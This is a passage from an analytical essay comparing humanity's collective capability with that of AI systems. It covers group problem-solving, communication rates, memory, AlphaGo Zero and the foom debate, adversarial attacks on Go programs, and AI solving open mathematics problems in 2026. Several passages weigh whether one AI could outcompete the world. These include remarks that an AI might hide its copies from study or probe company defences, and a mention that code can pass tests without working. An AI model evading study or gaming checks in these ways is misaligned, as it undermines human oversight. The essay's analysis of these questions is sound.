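The two accounts differ about how many people mattered, but in neither were 5,000 voters anything like 5,000 times as strong as one. In some work, such as picking fruit, people's contributions add up, but a chess team plays one move at a time, so its strength depends on the best idea that somebody has and the others accept. Another thousand voters add nothing unless one of them sees something new and can persuade the rest. One bad move can also undo many good ones. A team that finds an adequate move 99 times out of 100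 has a 61 per cent chance of playing fifty moves without a serious error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

A group does have one advantage over a lone player, because twenty analysts can examine twenty lines of play at the same time. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. The analysts' difficulty is combining their results before the deadline.

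Experiments on small groups show the same mixture of gains and limits. AI Impacts collected seven studies, published between 1924 and 2015, and in most of them groups did better than individuals:

- Shaw (1932) gave logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved far more of them. On the two hardest problems, which nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and it was mostly someone other than the proposer who rejected them.
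- Gordon (1924) asked people to estimate an object's weight. The average of a group's estimates was better than individual estimates, and it improved with the size of the group.
- Taylor and Faust (1952) used problems like the game of twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.
- Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them.
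- Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that a group that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. This had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence.

Part of the groups' success needs no cooperation. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. A group of four has to succeed more often than that before we can credit the discussion. Shaw's finding about rejected suggestions is better evidence that talking helps, since people seem to catch others' errors more easily than their own. But these studies involved small groups and short puzzles, so they are weak evidence about what thousands of people can do in a year.

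### How fast people can share what they know

Krush could read only so much of the forum in a day. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) summarises a study by the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues of how fast people convey information in speech. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read the same 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables a second by the information in each syllable, which is lower when the previous syllable makes it easy to guess. Spanish speakers produce many syllables with little information in each, while Vietnamese speakers produce fewer that carry more. The rate was about 39 bits a second in all the languages.

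Zheng and Meister put the rate for human behaviour in general even lower, at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Finger speed might explain this limit, so they also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Champions at memorising cards and binary digits manage between 5 and 18 bits a second.

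The gap between 39 and 10 bits a second probably comes mostly from different ways of measuring predictability. Coupé's team counted only the previous syllable as context, but a listener can also use the rest of the sentence and the subject of the conversation. Zheng and Meister take that wider context into account and estimate that a person following a talk in English takes in about 13 bits a second.

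In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thinks the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. His objection matters for robots and neuroscience, but less here, because people cannot send each other the signals that keep them upright. It does suggest that some skills are hard to pass on in words.

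Computer chips exchange data vastly faster. NVIDIA gives these speeds for Rubin, its current AI chip, here converted to bits and set beside the human figures:

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Human behaviour | about 10 |
| Speech | about 39 |
| One chip to the data-centre network, both directions together | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| One chip to the other chips in its rack | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| One chip to its own memory | 1.5 × 10^14 |

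If all 8 billion people talked at once, they would produce about 39 gigabytes of information a second. A single chip's network link can carry more than ten times as much.

The comparison overstates the chips' advantage, because much of what they exchange is raw intermediate results, whereas people send only conclusions. AI copies can also communicate as people do, by writing to each other, and AI agents that work in teams today mostly do. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, where a token is a piece of text about four characters long. At one bit per character, that is 400 bits a second, or about thirty times what a listener takes in. This is a large advantage, but far less than a factor of a hundred billion.

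The fast links matter more when a developer copies a whole model, which has no equivalent among people. NVIDIA's examples of current and coming models range from 235 billion to ten trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte per parameter, the largest is 10 terabytes. One chip's network link could send that in under a minute, while dictating it would take about 65,000 years.

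The links between units also affect how much is lost by dividing work among them. In people, the loss begins inside the head. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than behaviour conveys. By contrast, a Rubin chip's link to the network is only about 43 times slower than its link to its own memory. The ratios compare different kinds of signal, so they are only a rough guide, but they make it plausible that ten thousand chips can behave much more like one mind than ten thousand people can.

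### How much people remember

Memory is harder to measure, and estimates for a single person differ by factors of thousands. One method is to count synapses. Zheng and Meister assume 10^14 synapses and allow 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives about 50 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate because it assumes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain. The number of synapses is also uncertain, and Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites estimates from 10^13 to 10^15. His main objection to this method is that the brain is highly redundant, so a given synapse may not add to memory.

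The psychologist Thomas Landauer avoided this problem in 1986 by measuring what people could actually remember. In one test, he used people's accuracy at recognising pictures they had seen to estimate how much information they had kept, and got 10 to 14 bits per picture. Fourteen bits are enough to pick one item out of about 16,000. At 14 bits per item, a person who could recognise ten million separate things would need only about 18 megabytes. But recognising a picture is much easier than describing it from memory, so this figure is probably too low for everything a person knows.

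A third method sets an upper limit by calculating how much information a person could take in. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would receive about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and arrive at about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the figure from synapses. This estimate would be too low if people also learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister consider kittens whose brains rewired themselves after they grew up in a room painted with vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and even if they learned this perfectly, they gained only about two bits (log₂ 4.5 ≈ 2.2). This one example doesn't rule out faster unconscious learning of other kinds.

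A model with ten trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes. That is about 2,500 times the most a person could take in over a lifetime, 4 gigabytes, but only a fifth of a person's memory as estimated from synapses. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips has up to 42 petabytes of fast memory, not counting its disks. This equals the memories of 840 people by the synapse estimate, or about 10 million by the lifetime limit. The second comparison seems better because it concerns content rather than hardware.

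At 4 gigabytes each, 8 billion people hold 32 exabytes, as much as the fast memory of about 760 such data centres. But this total counts the same knowledge many times over. About 1.5 billion people speak English, and if each knows 20,000 words, they hold 30 trillion memories of words, mostly of the same 20,000. If each item is in the heads of *k* people, the distinct content is the total divided by *k*. If *k* is 1,000, the 32 exabytes contain only 32 petabytes of distinct content, which would fit in the fast memory of one such data centre.

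That calculation goes too far in the other direction, because everyone also knows things that nobody else does. If only 1 per cent of each person's 4 gigabytes is private, the private part comes to 320 petabytes, or about eight data centres. Much of it is of no use to anyone else, but some is very useful, such as a technician's knowledge of how a particular machine tends to fail. An AI with room to store all of this would still have to get it from the people who know it, at 39 bits a second or less.

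### The cost of another member

In a group of *n* people, each can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five people form 10 pairs. The World's core of about twenty analysts formed about 190, and the 5,000 people who voted on a typical move formed about 12.5 million.

Suppose that each member of a team has to spend ten minutes of an eight-hour day talking with each other member. With *n* members, each has 480 − 10(*n* − 1) minutes left for work. The team's total working time peaks at 100 hours a day, when it has about 25 members. Beyond that size, each new member takes up more of the others' time than they contribute, and with 49 members no one has any time left for work.

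Sensible organisations avoid this by using coordinators. If everyone reports to one coordinator, 5,000 people need only 4,999 links. But a coordinator who spends ten minutes with each person can see only 48 in an eight-hour day, so larger organisations add layers. If each manager deals with ten people, ten layers are enough to connect everyone on Earth, since 10^10 is more than 8 billion. Each layer passes up only a summary, though, so people higher up don't learn what a manager leaves out.

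Yudkowsky uses losses like these to argue that civilisation gets far less out of its brains than their number suggests. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he counts neurons and synapses to estimate that seven billion people perform about 10^26 operations a second, roughly ten times the central estimate based on Carlsmith. He points out that the mathematician John von Neumann did not have a visibly larger brain than other people. If the total measured what humanity could do, humanity should be at least as good at science as seven billion von Neumanns who could read each other's minds. It obviously isn't, so there must be large losses both within brains and between them.

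This argument compares civilisation with an ideal, and a real AI might waste most of its computing power too. The argument convincingly shows that an AI could compete with humanity while using much less computation than all human brains combined, but not that any particular AI will.

### Specialists, institutions and copies

Defenders of the collective reasonably reply that people rarely need to share everything they know. AI Impacts gives the example of making a pencil, which takes many processes, each with skills that are slow to learn. The people who mine the graphite don't have to explain mining to the people who cut the wood. Each group needs only a few facts about the others' work, and can learn some of those from prices. Teaching someone a job also usually takes less effort than letting them work it out.

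On this view, chess is an unfairly hard test for a crowd, because a collective does best when there are many different things to do. The World had to agree on one move at a time, whereas an economy does millions of jobs at once, most of which can be done separately. Kasparov needed four months of unusual effort for one game. If the World had challenged him to a thousand games at that level at once, he could not have kept up.

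Institutions don't remove the difficulty of reaching agreement, though. At move 58 the best analysts knew that the World was about to play a losing move, and they couldn't stop it. Large companies have the same trouble. According to an unsigned comment on the AI Impacts article, a company's share price often jumps when the company drops a policy that many people in the market had known for years was a mistake. Some problems are also hard to divide, because the solution depends on seeing how facts from several fields fit together, and two specialists who each have half of the answer may never find out.

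The reply is weaker against a single AI with many copies, because the copies can specialise too. They can work on a thousand games at once, and each can take up a different trade without years of school. The crowd had an advantage in breadth over Kasparov, but it wouldn't have one over an AI with enough chips, except where people know things the AI doesn't.

The copies still have to coordinate. A million of them, about as many as Anthropic might run of its Claude Fable 5 model, form half a trillion pairs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 180 set-ups, giving both the same budget. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of the question, a team with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every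 kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The teams spent part of their budget on messages between agents, which left less for the task.

These were 2025 models, and better ones may waste less, but copies of one model could still miss each other's mistakes. Shaw's groups did well partly because one person noticed another's mistakes, and the World's best chance to save its game came from coaches who disagreed with the forum. Copies have had the same training, so they are more likely to overlook the same thing, and a vote among them cancels fewer errors than a vote among as many different people.

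## AlphaGo Zero: one program and centuries of Go knowledge

Slow communication matters less when a group has centuries to pass on what it learns, and Go players have had thousands of years. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Generations of players developed opening patterns, proverbs and books, and taught them to children from an early age. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind described a program that had learned Go without any of this knowledge and was far stronger than any person.

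An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player with 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started with little more than the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned.

### The learning loop

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program improves them through self-play, which means playing both sides of every game, in a loop of four steps:

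1. *Search.* Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step the search takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network proposes and shifts towards those that turn out well.
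2. *Play.* The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. These counts usually favour much better moves than the network's own proposals. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. *Training.* The program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
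4. *Replacement.* The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and takes over if it wins more than 55 per cent of them.

In the third step, the program tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's probability. The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and the second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search gave a high one. The full formula has another term that discourages very large parameters.

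A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games for the network to learn from. This is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement, because the program got better at Go but could not change the learning method its engineers had designed.

The first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, or about 19 games a second. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, although it ran on four of Google's AI chips and its opponent on 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

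Much of this strength came from computation during the game. On Silver and colleagues' rating scale, the program from the 40-day run scored 5,185, but its network scored only 3,055 when it chose moves without search. By the rating formula from the previous section, the full program would lose to the network alone about once in 200,000 games.

### Why human knowledge gave no lasting protection

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

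AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some for new ones. It learned about ladders, in which one player chases another's stones diagonally across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

AlphaGo Zero probably didn't need more games than people have played. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, used a million games between strong human players, all from a single website. But one network learned from all of AlphaGo Zero's games, whereas a human player can study only a tiny fraction of the games other people have played.

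Human knowledge gave players no lasting advantage, mainly because good play follows from the rules. The program could use the rules to simulate any sequence of moves exactly, without a real board. Checking who won took very little computation, because it only required counting points. Given enough computation, a program could work out for itself what players had discovered over centuries.

Few other fields have both advantages. If finding out who won each game had taken a day, playing 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could have done it in about 13 years, but then the learner would have needed help from a large part of the economy. Nobody has an exact simulator of the human body, so a program can't learn which drugs are safe by playing against itself.

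The method carried over to other board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. Until then, the best chess programs had depended on years of tuning by people.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson about "foom", slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. He understood Hanson to be arguing that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on parts from many specialised companies, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero discarded the accumulated knowledge of Go and played better without it, and one laboratory built it with a simple design. In about two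 years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, without redesigning themselves.

He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system. He pointed out that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must therefore assume that the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a mind that thinks that fast.

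Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Programmers already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another of these. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think that the next tool would be the last one needed. He had responded to earlier progress in Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias, arguing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains and that big jumps are rare.

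Hanson's point about breadth seems right, because skill at Go is a very small part of capability. But the result should still have shifted his view somewhat. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that big innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind, and AlphaGo Zero was such an innovation within Go.

Language models are a better test because they are much broader. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models from 2019 and 2020. They had a simple, standard design, were trained with a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how far simple designs can go. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they needed the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero could do without.

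DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. It published its method, and by 2019 others had built ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo beat the other two after a training run equivalent to 513 days on one graphics chip. This fits Hanson's picture, in which improvements spread. If DeepMind had kept its method secret, its lead might have lasted much longer.

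### Lee's objection

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks that games have misled people about AI. His essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, argues from chess, but the argument applies equally to Go. In both games, players see the whole board and know exactly what each move will do, so more computation always helps. Inventing a product or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on computation, and Lee says that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be moved from one use to another. Knowing about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, and thinks the best rocket designer will probably come from a rocket company.

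Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task. But he suspected in 2023 that on many tasks it would level off near human ability once it had learned what people know. He compares AI to a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180.

AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human without studying human games. A program can go beyond human knowledge wherever people have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know and the program can check new results with little computation. AI systems have since done this in mathematics too, by proving theorems that nobody had proved.

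Lee's example of Thomas Edison is more convincing. Edison tried 1,600 materials as filaments for the light bulb, and thinking harder would not have told him how long each one would last. Lee raised this with Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place. That would reduce the number of experiments, but it's hard to see how it could eliminate them.

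Even if Lee is right about experiments, that doesn't mean there must be many separate AIs, since copies of one model can specialise too. The AI would be held back by a lack of knowledge that it can't get, either because nobody has made the observations or because those who have won't share them.

### Beating a superhuman program

A system that is far better than people on average can still have weaknesses that people can exploit. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see the KataGo network's output for any position but not its parameters. With less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

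The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late. The attacker is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer, and one human player used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, including new ones that online players found. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won when the defending program searched about 65,000 positions per move.

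| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Each of the first two defences worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but not against new variations that a human player could answer just as easily. More search sometimes helped. One new attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the program does will rarely expose its mistakes.

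A network that mixes both designs did better in a test by Ju and colleagues, cutting the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But the test used 24 games from the original attack, and the earlier defences had also held up against known attacks.

Ordinary play is very different. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

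The attacks suggest that the rest of the economy could defeat a single AI without matching its general ability, by finding one serious weakness that all its copies share. But Wang and colleagues could test a fixed copy as often as they liked, and an AI that hid its copies or kept learning would be harder to study. The weakness also seems to have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary games until a program was used to search for it. An AI could use the same method against any company whose defences it could test as freely.

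### The same loop in language models

AI companies now use a similar loop to train language models. After the model has learned from human text, its developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or code that must pass tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The improved model then makes new attempts. DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning often resembles a debate, learned partly in this way. Making many attempts serves the same purpose as AlphaGo Zero's tree search, because the best attempt is better than a typical one and the model can learn from it.

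The loop works less smoothly for language models than in Go. A Go game always has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from every game, and its opponent was always about as strong as it was. If a language model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, 200 attempts will produce about four successes to learn from, but if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reward and it learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. The check can also be faulty, as when code passes the tests without doing its job.

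Mathematics comes closest to Go in this respect, because software can check every step of a proof even if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true.

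## Mathematics in 2026: AI models and a whole profession

In the second half of 2026, AI models solved open problems in mathematics far faster than the world's mathematicians ever had. This is the closest case to a direct test of one AI against a whole profession. The problems came from the profession itself, and solving them required no experiments or factories.

In August OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. On 28 August the company began training a new model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, this model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The Navier–Stokes problem is a question about the equations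 of fluid flow, and it carried a million-dollar prize.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the new model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

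TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it completely solved 63 per cent of those 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. It therefore completely solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given.

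Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert to very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the full cost of each result was between $1,000 and $11,000, which a mathematician earns in a month or two.

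About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks only the theorem stated in the code, so somebody still has to compare that with the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, recommends this comparison for any code that an AI has written. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a conjecture of Christer Lech, which had been open since 1960, proves only an intermediate result. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

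### One result: how regularly the primes occur

One of the most important results concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A simple formula predicts roughly how many primes lie below any number *x*, and mathematicians have long wanted to know how far wrong it can be. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of the error to the zeta function, which starts from the infinite sum

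ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here *s* is a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. Mathematicians extend the function to points where the sum has no finite value and look for its zeros, the points where it equals 0. The zeros that affect the primes all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and they are symmetrical about the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. If no zero has a real part above θ, the formula for the primes is wrong by at most about x^θ. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros lie on the centre line, which would make θ equal to 1/2, the lowest possible value.

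Before 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip that narrows further up, so they had no bound with θ below 1. The model proved that θ is at most 7/8. By symmetry, no zero has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. About 5 × 10^77 primes lie below 10^80. The new result limits the error in estimating that number to about 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

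The proof is 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues report that it contains a new sieve, a way of counting numbers by striking out those with unwanted factors. They also report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The proof therefore relies largely on human ideas, but no person had managed to combine them. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says that no one imagined getting this far without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

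The bound of 7/8 was the best known for only 45 days. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

### Counting solved problems

The simplest way to tell whether an AI is more capable than a profession is to count the problems each solves in a year. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 were settled, and when. Thirty-two were settled in the six months before December 2026, whereas mathematicians settled at most 31 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is about seventy times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four.

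The count includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI. Ranking by mentions also favours famous problems, which AI companies most want to solve, so the share of all open problems that have been solved is probably much lower than a third. But another ranking suggests that the progress is broad. Language models ranked the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by comparing them in pairs and judging which was more important. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release alone contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

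djbinder finds that counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release they make up 21 per cent. One might expect them to make up most AI results, since a computer can search through many candidates and one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture.

A more serious difficulty is that open problems are the ones people have failed to solve. If a student gets only the exam questions that the rest of the class got wrong, a good score doesn't show that the student would beat the class on the whole exam. A fairer comparison is with how many of the 4,000 problems mathematicians would have solved in the same time without AI. From 1992 to 2025, they settled about 0.9 per cent of djbinder's hundred problems a year. At that rate, they would have settled about four of the 4,000 in the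 39 days between the start of the model's training and the release. Less famous problems may be easier, but even at five times that rate, mathematicians would have settled only about twenty. The model completely solved more than ten times that many.

On this evidence, one model did more to solve open problems than the entire profession could have done without AI. It still did not outperform everyone else, because everyone else now has AI too. Anthropic's models finished what OpenAI's had begun on the zeta function, and OpenAI says it is working to release its own model. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can check their own papers in Lean. So far the improvements have spread within weeks or months, much as Hanson would have predicted, although the companies keep their best models to themselves for a while.

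### Solving problems and leading a field

A second measure is whether the AI solves problems that nobody else could. Decades of failure are good evidence that people wouldn't have solved a problem soon, though nobody can prove that they never would have. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The main result is a space that has the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere but cannot be matched to it smoothly. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), and there are infinitely many, according to the papers.

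Progress on elliptic curves has been more modest. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. A simple rule combines known solutions in fractions to make new ones, and the rank of the curve is roughly the number of solutions needed to generate all the others. For y² = x³ − 2, the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5 is enough, so the rank is 1. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle the main question, which is whether ranks have any limit.

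Researchers who lead a field also decide which questions are worth asking. OpenAI gave the model its 4,000 problems, so the release is little evidence of whether the model could have chosen good ones. But there are some signs that it can do more than answer questions. One of its papers concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results in the release, so the model's discoveries had already begun to build on each other. Building on earlier results is how a field advances, but it also spreads mistakes, as the single sign error in three papers showed.

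Many mathematicians think that counting solutions overlooks the purpose of mathematics. In July, Terence Tao argued that the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. The idea is older than AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

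The October release shows what the medallists are worried about. It includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reactions the day after the release. She compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics and complained about irrelevant citations and unexplained steps. But she also described a completely new kind of code at the centre of the proof, and thought people had a lot to learn from it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) added that hardly any of the release's proofs had yet been understood by a human.

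How much this counts against the model depends on whose understanding matters. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that for Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, the goal is *human* understanding. By that standard, no AI can overtake people, however good it becomes, because its own understanding doesn't count. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it is little help in judging what an AI can do. If understanding an idea means being able to use it in new places, the model seems to have some understanding. When Moshkovitz asked Astra about two of the proof's central claims, it also gave a clear statement of them, assembled from different parts of the paper. AI may therefore come to do much of the explaining as well.

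The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an event at which contestants prompt AI models to solve research problems, lists things that mathematicians do besides solving problems. They explain their methods at conferences, train students, and take care not to beat colleagues to a result those colleagues have nearly finished. OpenAI's model did none of these things. An AI could probably prove theorems for years without doing them, but they would matter a great deal if it needed mathematicians to follow its lead.

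### What the models took from mathematicians

The model draws most heavily on the mathematical literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that rely on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. The Navier–Stokes solution took OpenAI's agents 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points out that it came after a long history of human research.

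Sauer's example also suggests why the model did so well. It had learned from the literature of many fields, so it could combine ideas that specialists in different fields might never have brought together. Mathematicians had written down most of what they knew, so a single system could absorb their collective knowledge unusually easily.

The problems came from people too. Paul Erdős, who posed a great many, asked one of them in 1981, and a website now lists it as number 1102. According to Quanta Magazine, someone who had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics and now works for a customer-service company left the first comment on the problem's page in October 2025. A problem is on such a list because somebody thought it precise enough to answer and interesting enough to write down.

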